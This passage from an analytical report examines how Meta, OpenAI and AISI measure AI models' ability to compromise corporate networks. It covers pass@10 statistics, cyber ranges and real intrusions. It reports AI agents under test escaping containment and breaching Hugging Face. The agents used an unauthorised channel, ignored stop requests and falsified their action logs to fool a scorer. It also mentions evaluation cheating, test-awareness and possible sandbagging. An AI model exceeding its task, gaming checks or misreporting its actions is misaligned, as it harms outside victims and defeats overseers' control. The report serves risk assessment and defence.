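Meta uses the less resource-intensive tests to decide which models need the more intensive ones. Before testing, it sets up each model to match the planned release. If only Meta's staff will use the model, Meta tests the basic version. For an app or API, it adds tools and supporting software. If it plans to publish the weights, it also trains the model further, because outsiders could do the same. The same model can therefore receive different ratings for different kinds of release.

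The first stage is a suite of simple, single-target challenges in several categories, which the model must solve without hints. If the model's pass@10 is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" and can stop testing. Otherwise, Meta moves on to harder tests. In a category of 20 challenges, a model would reach 75 per cent by solving 15 of them at least once in ten tries each.

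Until the harder tests are complete, Meta rates the model provisionally High and holds back that form of release. In the main hard test for Cyber 1, the model tries to compromise a network of many machines with standard defences, from first entry to the final goal.

To confirm a High rating, Meta looks for "reliable and consistent success" on realistic and difficult challenges. Its example is a model that completes at least one corporate-scale network from end to end, measured by pass@10, without setting off any alerts. The example doesn't fit the rule very well, because a model that failed nine times and succeeded once would seem to match the example, but few people would call it reliable. Meta may have intended this leniency, since a real attacker can also try again.

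Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of Cybench on single tries. With ten tries it should solve at least that many, and quite possibly more than 75 per cent, so its Cybench results alone would probably not have cleared it. But it scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer attack scenarios. Meta rated the model's cyber risk "moderate or lower", citing a "substantial gap" between its abilities and those needed to automate the attacks in Meta's framework.

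### What ten attempts are worth

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A model that succeeds 13 per cent of the time therefore scores about 75 per cent, enough to reach Meta's threshold, and one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time scores 97 per cent.

This makes the first stage very sensitive, which suits its purpose. Meta uses the simple challenges to rule out danger, and a false alarm leads only to further testing. The same sensitivity is harder to justify in the final stage, where Meta decides whether the model is dangerous.

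The formula applies to one challenge at a time, so it can mislead when applied to an average. Two models could both average 30 per cent on ten puzzles but have very different pass@10 scores. A model with a 30 per cent chance at each puzzle would score 97 per cent, while one that always solves the same three and never solves the others would score 30 per cent, and more attempts would not help it. GPT-5.4's results on CyScenarioBench seem to lie between these extremes. It averaged an 11 per cent success rate but solved 5 of 11 scenarios (45 per cent) at least once. If every scenario had been equally hard, ten attempts at each should have solved about 69 per cent of them. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts the model made, so the shortfall might mean that some scenarios were beyond it or just that it had fewer than ten attempts.

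Testers reset the network after each attempt, whereas a real victim may notice a failure and close the way in. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of locking the attacker out for good. The chance of success within ten tries is then

*p* × (1 − *r*¹⁰) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

| Success rate per attempt | Ten tries with no lockout | If one failure in ten causes a lockout | If half of failures cause a lockout |
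|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 75% | 55% | 23% |
| 30% | 97% | 80% | 46% |
| 60% | More than 99% | 94% | 75% |

A watchful security team makes the biggest difference against an unreliable agent. If half of all failed attempts end in a lockout, the attacker's overall chance of success falls by more than two-thirds when the agent succeeds on 13 per cent of attempts, but by only a quarter when it succeeds on 60 per cent.

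Real attempts also depend on one another, which can help the attacker. An agent that fails may keep a map of the network or a working password for its next attempt, but a test that starts each attempt fresh removes that advantage. However, if an agent fails at Norcote because it can't find any weakness there, nine more attempts may not help. Pass@10 is best treated as a measure of what a model can sometimes do.

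### The Last Ones

The most informative public results come from The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI built to simulate an attack on a corporate network. It has about 20 machines in four zones, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, so the test doesn't measure whether the agent can break in from outside.

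AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole 32-step attack in 3 of its 10 runs, which AISI had not seen any model do before. This implies that its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's advantage probably came from sometimes getting past a few hard steps in the second half of the attack.

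AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview improved without a new model release, so a developer that tests an early version and ships a later one could underestimate the released version's capability.

Ten runs are too few to rank these models reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten, and about 26 to 88 per cent for six in ten. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The results on The Last Ones neither support nor refute a small difference between the two models.

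AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment of the kind that runs Norcote's factories. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure to complete the range revealed little about its skill with industrial machines. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

Open-weight models have started to complete The Last Ones too. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports one success in ten attempts. In their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the institutes still placed it "significantly below" the most recent leading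 models. One success in ten attempts would satisfy pass@10 on a challenge, but The Last Ones has none of the defences in Meta's example.

### What an attempt costs

A run on The Last Ones that used its full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the best of its time, so an attacker could buy 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one with Opus and still not complete the range. AISI's comparison does not cover Mythos Preview. If a run with it cost $850, ten times as much as one with Opus 4.6, the average cost of completing the range, including failed runs, would be about $2,800 at a success rate of 3 in 10 and about $1,400 at 6 in 10.

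Twenty hours of an expert's time could easily cost as much as the higher figure, so Mythos Preview may not have been much cheaper than a person on this network. Its advantage would be that an attacker can start a hundred runs in the same afternoon. The estimate covers only computing, not the cost of getting into the network.

### Other test networks

Academic studies have used more networks than AISI, mostly with older models. *Incalmo* (2025) tested existing AI attack systems on ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each, which the researchers based on public reports of real attacks and earlier academic work. It ran five trials for most systems and found the systems "largely unable" to carry out attacks across many machines. One system needed a person to do part of the work.

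*Incalmo* gave separate scores for whether an attack succeeded and whether the attacker got everything of value, because a real company often has several important databases. Meta's 2025 requirement of "comprehensive theft" makes the same distinction. *Incalmo*'s results are now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are more than a year older than Mythos Preview.

*AEGIS* (2026) found that most earlier evaluations used single machines, simple networks without internal divisions, or simulations, or covered only one narrow part of the problem. It used a network from a large cyber defence exercise, with 41 computers and servers, five network devices and four separate zones. The zones make this network more like Norcote's segmented one than most earlier test environments were.

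*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI-driven security testing, concludes that current multi-machine tests are too small, too simple and too static to support claims about large companies. A real network changes while an attacker is inside it, as employees log in and out, administrators replace servers and passwords can stop working. The review also notes that test networks are expensive to build and maintain, which helps explain why AISI had only two ranges in its spring tests.

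*RangeFactory* (2026), from researchers at Peking University, addresses the cost by assembling networks automatically. The system starts with separate vulnerable machines, works out which ones an attacker could chain together, and tests the result by carrying out the attack. The researchers produced 1,148 networks covering 287 distinct attack chains.

With that many networks, a tester can test whether an agent has a general skill or only works on one layout. But checking each network by completing the attack excludes any network where the attack fails. A model's success rate on the collection would therefore be higher than its success rate against companies picked at random.

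### How fast scores are rising

AISI estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, revising its November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the new rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate.

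Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, made a separate estimate with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks about three hours long half of the time. Much of the difference between this result and Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes may come from the easier 50 per cent standard.

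Two estimates put the doubling time at around five months. They used different tasks and experts, so together they are fairly good evidence that progress on short tasks has been fast. When AISI recalculated its estimate leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human completion times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

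AISI's suite has too few long tasks to measure today's best models precisely. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but the suite cannot show by how much.

These trends are also hard to convert into a date when models could compromise a company. At a doubling every 4.7 months, a model that could manage 16-minute tasks in September 2025 would have successors that could manage 20-hour tasks in early 2028. Yet Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack, in April 2026. The two results are compatible because AISI's trend requires 80 per cent reliability and allows 2.5 million tokens, whereas Mythos Preview needed to succeed only occasionally and could use 40 times as many. A projection that ignored the attacker's budget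 and tolerance for failure would have put the date almost two years too late.

### Missing defenders

The Last Ones has no active defenders and little defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding falls well short of Meta's 2025 category, which required the victim to be protected according to best practices.

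Even a small chance of triggering an alarm at each step would add up over 32 steps. If the chance were 1 per cent per step, an otherwise perfect agent would finish unnoticed about 72 per cent of the time. That figure would fall to 19 per cent if the chance were 5 per cent per step, and to 3 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

If an agent completes the range in 60 per cent of runs, as the newer Mythos Preview did, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, it would finish without an alarm in about 12 per cent of runs. Over ten runs, it would have about a 71 per cent chance of doing so at least once. An agent that usually triggers an alarm could therefore meet Meta's example for a High rating, provided that the testers reset the network each time. Against Norcote, it might not get another attempt after the first alarm.

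These calculations may underestimate the models. An agent has no reason to avoid triggering alarms when it knows they have no consequences. It might behave quite differently if it had to stay hidden, though the extra caution might also use up its budget. AISI said in April 2026 that it planned to test models on ranges with monitoring and live incident response. Its ranges still lacked these features in July, and the list of posts on its blog up to late October includes no results from a defended range.

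### Scores that are too low or too high

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit it. Token limits are the clearest example of weak elicitation. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. A fixed limit also disadvantages models that use many tokens per step. Attackers, however, can keep paying for tokens as long as the likely reward justifies it.

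Refusals can also lower scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again. Meta usually tests versions without safeguards, gives agents a large token budget and reads their records for failures that would be easy to fix. Such failures can come from the software around the model. When an agent stalls halfway through a network, AISI cannot tell from progress alone whether the agent lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. Better supporting software might fix the second problem within weeks, without any change to the model.

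A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, Muse Spark hardly ever mentioned being tested, and Meta did not find sufficient evidence that it was deliberately underperforming.

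Those findings make it unlikely that Muse Spark was hiding an ability to attack networks. They are less reassuring in general, because Meta accepts that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible. Conversely, a model that recognizes a cyber range as a simulation may attack more boldly than it would attack a real company, so its score could fairly measure its skill without reliably predicting how it would behave on a real network.

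Other problems inflate scores. Solutions to public puzzles may appear in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of solving the puzzle. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached the goal before counting a success.

### The results against the definition

The table compares the main results with the elements of automated compromise. Its last row shows what a model would demonstrate if it met Meta's example for a High rating.

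| Result | Full chain | Strong defences | Undetected | Reliable | Cheap | Varied networks | No human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on AISI's expert puzzles | No | No | Not tested | 73% | Probably | No | Yes |
| Muse Spark on CyScenarioBench | No | Not shown | Not shown | 0% | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Newer Mythos Preview on AISI's two ranges | Partly; access given | No | Not tested | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | Probably | Two | Yes, once inside |
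| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | Partly; access given | No | Not tested | 3 of 10 | Probably | One | Yes, once inside |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | Partly; access given | No | Not tested | 1 of 10 | Unclear | One | Yes, once inside |
| Meta's example for High | Yes | Standard defences | Yes | One success in ten may be enough | Not required | One is enough | Not stated |

The newer Mythos Preview comes closest of the models. It did the equivalent of many hours of expert labour alone on two different networks. It did not have to break into them, avoid defenders or stay hidden, which are the parts of the job that Norcote's security spending is meant to make difficult.

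Passing Meta's test would fill most of those gaps but leave others. One undetected success on one defended network would be strong evidence that a model can compromise a company, but weak evidence that it can do so often or on other networks. A better test would start outside the network, have defenders who respond, and use many network layouts, including some with no planned route to the goal. Testers would report the success rate per attempt, the alarms raised, and the full cost of failed attempts.

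Such a test would need far more than ten attempts to rule the capability out. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would still fail all ten attempts in about one in every 20 tests. With 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would be about as likely to fail every one. Even a 3 per cent success rate could matter, since a gang that attacked 2,000 companies would compromise about 60. The computing for 100 attempts would cost only $8,500 at Opus 4.6's price, so the main obstacle is building the networks and finding people to defend them.

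## What intrusions in the real world show

Real intrusions lack the controls of a test, but they happen on networks that weren't built as test targets, and the victims have a strong reason to defend themselves. The public cases since 2025 fall into two groups. In some, spies and criminals used a developer's model to attack organisations they had chosen. In others, developers were testing their own models, and the agents attacked outside companies without anyone telling them to. The same questions apply to both: who set the goal, how strong the victim's defences were, how far the intruder got, what people contributed, who noticed, and what the victim lost.

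### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against "a handful", or about one in six if that means five.

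Human operators chose each target and gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. The model then explored the networks, found weaknesses, broke into them, moved laterally and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators decided when to go from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

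Those approvals probably mattered more than their length suggests, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have obtained logins that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign therefore fell short of the "complete end to end automation" in Meta's 2025 scenario, although Claude did much more than give advice.

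Security researchers questioned the account when it came out. Anthropic had named no victims and had published none of the technical traces other defenders could use to find the same intruder, so outsiders could not check its figures. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred the model's independence partly from the pace of its requests, which peaked at several operations a second. That pace shows nobody was typing each command, but not that the model made the difficult decisions. The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and ordinary software could already scan a network unattended.

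If agents take over 80 to 90 per cent of the work skilled people used to do, the same people can attempt five to ten times as many attacks. The increase is smaller if software already did much of the model's share of the work.

Anthropic noticed the campaign from activity on its own service, then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims. It did not describe the victims' defences or estimate their losses, but it reported that the model had searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information. The group seems to have passed its network access to other teams. Banning its accounts would have stopped it from using the model, but would not necessarily have removed the intruders from the victims' networks.

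### Criminals and spies in 2026

Other attackers soon used much the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, this time with technical traces for several of them.

The most damaging criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to press the company for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In one theft, they began copying data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from a single stolen login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

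Several of these attacks went through shared suppliers, where an intrusion could do far more harm than one at Norcote. One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also copied login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that copying. An attack on another supplier exposed data from thousands of organisations. These were thefts, and they did not interrupt the customers' work as a payroll provider's failure would. Anthropic gives no total for the losses.

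A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The attacker then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, using the same route each time with small changes. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Still, this is the kind of volume one would expect from the argument about skilled labour.

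The clearest compromise of a whole organisation came from an espionage operation. Anthropic links the operators to Russian intelligence, in line with earlier public reports, and says they targeted more than 20 organisations. At a North African government technology authority, they took over the central account server, the equivalent of Norcote's login system. They copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The model ran commands and moved through networks itself, but the operators directed it.

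In a third operation, a Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That may come close to Amazon's threshold, which concerns someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. However, one of the students had already interned at a security company, so the group had some prior experience.

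CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes AI as having removed the skill advantage that separated state hackers from lone criminals. The cases support this claim better for the number of victims than for the depth of the intrusions. A hacktivist working alone broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. A website is usually much easier to compromise than a company's internal network.

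People generally still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Their help may explain how attackers did so much with the models they had. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models, and the company's Opus 4.6 completed only half of the steps in The Last Ones on average. An operator can help an agent past a step where it would stall, so a model that fails a range test can still do most of the work in a real theft.

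Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. Its wider data come from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Such use is often closer to assistance than to an automated intrusion. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated AI systems rather than for their technical skill.

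The data also leave out attackers Anthropic failed to catch and those who used another company's model. No provider monitors a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private computers, so the published cases cannot show how common such attacks are.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. Agents reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent this, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to enter another company's servers.

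OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' records for 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations found about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They joined gradually, and once one had found a way to get data, hundreds used it within hours. The attack may therefore have needed far fewer than 700 agents.

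The agents were not especially well organised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that divided up the work and offered each other help, but also some that got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

#### How far the agents got

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They spread through several clusters (groups of servers that work together) and collected logins for databases and other internal services. They also copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its platform, and the company verified that the software it distributes was clean.

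Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They averaged nearly three a minute for four and a half days, including a weekend.

This evidence covers two conditions that were missing from the tests on The Last Ones. The agents began outside the victim's network, and people and software were defending it. Nobody had designed a route to the goal.

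It is less clear whether Hugging Face was best-practice protected. Some of the flaws were zero-days, but the agents also used logins that some of the platform's users had left exposed on the internet. Afterwards, Hugging Face tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its alerting so that a serious alarm would reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests its response had been slower before. Hugging Face would probably count as "reasonably hardened" in OpenAI's sense, but nobody has shown that it met Meta's 2025 standard.

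#### What the agents wanted

No person directed the attack. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that some of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One of them paused for this reason, and another agent then told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline. In GTG-1002's campaign, a person decided whether to go ahead.

The investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also described the attack as a search for solutions, and reported that the models had obtained some from Hugging Face's production database. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the required answers for any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that their answers would pass as legitimate.

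OpenAI's later account partly supports that conclusion. Many agents kept attacking for days after they had the correct answer, because they had read that the scorer also checked how a model reached it. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The intrusion was still end-to-end in the sense that the agents started from the outside, reached private data and took it. But it fell short of Meta's 2025 scenario because they took only limited data and demanded no ransom.

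#### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day.

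Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that could have alerted it earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what this meant.

Hugging Face's investigators also had a problem that Norcote's security team might face. They tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The investigators used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

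Neither company has given a figure for what the damage cost or what the attack cost to run. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace logins. OpenAI had let some agents do far more reasoning than its customers can buy, so a criminal might have had to spend a lot to do the same.

#### OpenAI's own network

OpenAI was also compromised between 13 and 19 July, when its own agents broke into its internal systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The company reports no effect on customer data or products. The agents had started inside OpenAI's infrastructure, which gave them an advantage over any outside attacker.

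OpenAI's control over its own models did not prevent the intrusion, which makes the earlier concern about developers' safeguards much less hypothetical. METR and Redwood also found that the agents had put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but false records could also mislead OpenAI's security staff.

### Other attacks by agents under test

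Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that Claude models had breached three organisations during evaluations. In August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a flaw at one company. According to Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026), the outside testing firm Irregular had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access, and said the same problem had affected Anthropic's tests.

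Capacity treats all three developers' cases as one recurring failure. In each case, nothing kept the test separate from the real world. But OpenAI's models defeated controls, while Meta's model had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test, so the Meta case is weaker evidence of skill. It also doesn't contradict Meta's rating of the earlier Muse Spark as "moderate or lower".

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports allegations that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and that the company told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count covers incidents OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed attacks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Australian case as the hacking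 of a government website, but neither article explains how well the sites were defended or how much data the models reached.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing practices, and OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Misuse and unrequested attack

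Meta wrote Cyber 1 in 2025 to address deliberate misuse, such as the attacks by GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates. By contrast, nobody intended the Hugging Face breach, and this difference affects what each case is evidence for.

The misuse cases show what attackers could get from publicly sold models with safeguards in place, whereas the Hugging Face breach shows what models could do with reduced safeguards and an unusually large budget. A criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account in July 2026 probably could not have got the same help. Someone who had stolen the weights, or who had an equally capable open-weight model, might have.

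An agent under test may also do less damage than a criminal would. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to improve a test score, so they had no reason to disable the platform or demand money. Once they controlled some of its servers, they could probably have done more harm than they did.

Refusals, account bans and customer vetting make misuse harder, but they do nothing to stop a model from attacking during its developer's own tests. Preventing such attacks depends on isolating the model, monitoring it, and training it not to exceed its task. The breach led OpenAI to strengthen all three safeguards and later to pause some of its work.

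### The cases against the definition

The table compares the best-documented cases with the five elements of Meta's 2025 definition. "Unknown" means that no public account settles the question.

| Case | Who wanted the attack | Automated | End to end | Best-practice protected | Whole organisation | Cheaper or faster than hired criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | The operators | Mostly; people approved the main steps | Yes, in some intrusions | Unknown | Probably, in at least one | Probably faster; cost unknown |
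| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | The operators | Mostly; nearly all the work in one case | Yes, including extortion | Unknown | In at least one case, all cloud systems | Hours in some cases; cost unknown |
| Russian espionage, North African authority | The operators | Partly; under their direction | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody | Yes | Yes, but for limited data | Doubtful | Several clusters | Days; cost unknown and probably high |
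| OpenAI's research systems, 2026 | Nobody | Yes | Partly; started inside | Unknown | One research cluster | Unknown |
| Company breached in Meta's test, 2026 | Nobody | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Fully automated intrusion has happened outside a laboratory, most clearly at Hugging Face. Agents chose the company as a target, broke in, moved through its systems and took data without human direction. Deliberate attackers have also completed thefts across whole organisations, with agents doing much of the work. Some of these thefts took only hours, but skilled criminals can also work quickly, and nobody has published a comparison with the same attack done by people alone.

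The evidence is weakest on victims' defenses and the cost of attacks. No account shows that a victim had consistently followed security guidance before an agent compromised it, and none gives the full cost of an attack, including failed attempts. The cases also don't show how reliably agents succeed. OpenAI reported finding no other breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face, but it has not published how many companies its agents tried to enter, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

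No public case combines everything in Meta's 2025 scenario. The criminals had a motive and did real damage, but people were guiding their agents. The agents at Hugging Face needed no guidance, but they had reduced safeguards and a very large budget, and they were not seeking a ransom. Open-weight models are the most likely way for these conditions to be combined, and OpenAI expects them to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they trail by the four to seven months AISI estimated, they would match the agents of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. However, AISI measured that lag on tests, not on companies that were actively defending themselves.

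## How the cyber category compares with chemical and biological weapons

Most safety frameworks that cover cyberattacks also cover chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Meta each use the same level names for both. A model that helps a thief steal a company's valve designs can therefore get the same High rating as one that helps a terrorist spread a disease, although the harms have little in common.

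### The levels side by side

Meta lists three chemical and biological outcomes, CB 1 to CB 3. In CB 1, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. In CB 2, highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones, and in CB 3 they develop biological weapons with new capabilities. The danger rises from CB 1 to CB 3, whereas Meta's three cyber outcomes are different kinds of attack, so Cyber 3 is not a more advanced version of Cyber 1.

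OpenAI also rates a model High if it gives "novice" actors, meaning people with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts in its most dangerous class. It is also Critical if it can use connected laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

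| Level or outcome | Chemical and biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, first outcome | People of low or moderate skill obtain known, medium-impact weapons | AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out an attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss |
| Meta, second outcome | Experts obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | AI finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software, with the same scale of harm |
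| Meta, third outcome | Experts develop biological weapons with new capabilities | Large-scale fraud, extortion and scams, with the same scale of harm |
| OpenAI, High | Novices can create known threats | Attacks scale up, for example through end-to-end automation against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts can create novel threats, or AI can make a threat unaided | AI builds zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a goal alone |

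The biological levels depend mostly on who gets help and whether the weapon is already known. The cyber levels depend more on how much of the attack the model automates and how well defended the target is. OpenAI's biological levels include automation only at Critical, where the model needs a laboratory it can control, while an agent attacking Norcote needs only a computer.

OpenAI also grades practical help differently in cyber and biology. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the lowest cyber tier includes material technical help with a live attack that uses known methods. In biology, help that enables a novice to create a known threat is in the second tier. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but criminals already carry out many cyberattacks of known kinds, so help with one more adds less danger.

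Meta's chemical and biological outcomes have no minimum level of harm. If a small group used a model to make a known weapon and never released it, CB 1 would still have occurred. Cyber 1 worked in a similar way until April 2026, when Meta revised it to require casualties or significant financial loss. Meta changed the chemical and biological outcomes much less in that revision, mainly by adding chemical weapons to CB 2 and replacing a CB 1 scenario about laboratory skills with one about making weak attacks more harmful.

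### Severity, frequency and recovery

OpenAI warns that a novel biological agent "could cause millions of deaths", with few safeguards available to society. It gives no death toll for Critical cyber capabilities, though it mentions catastrophe from the hacking of military or industrial systems. Destructive software can spread by itself, as NotPetya did, but its victims can disconnect their machines and rebuild them, whereas deaths from a contagious disease can't be reversed.

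The gap is narrower at the High level. OpenAI describes the biological risk at that level as more likely and more frequent attacks with known agents, much as High in cyber concerns a greater volume of existing attacks. Past attacks by small groups have killed far fewer than millions of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

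Intrusions happen every day, whereas biological attacks are very rare. If a model doubled the number of successful intrusions, insurers and police might notice within a year, but doubling the very small chance of a biological attack might have no visible effect for decades. Developers can use cyber incidents to correct their safeguards, but they may not get that chance with a biological weapon.

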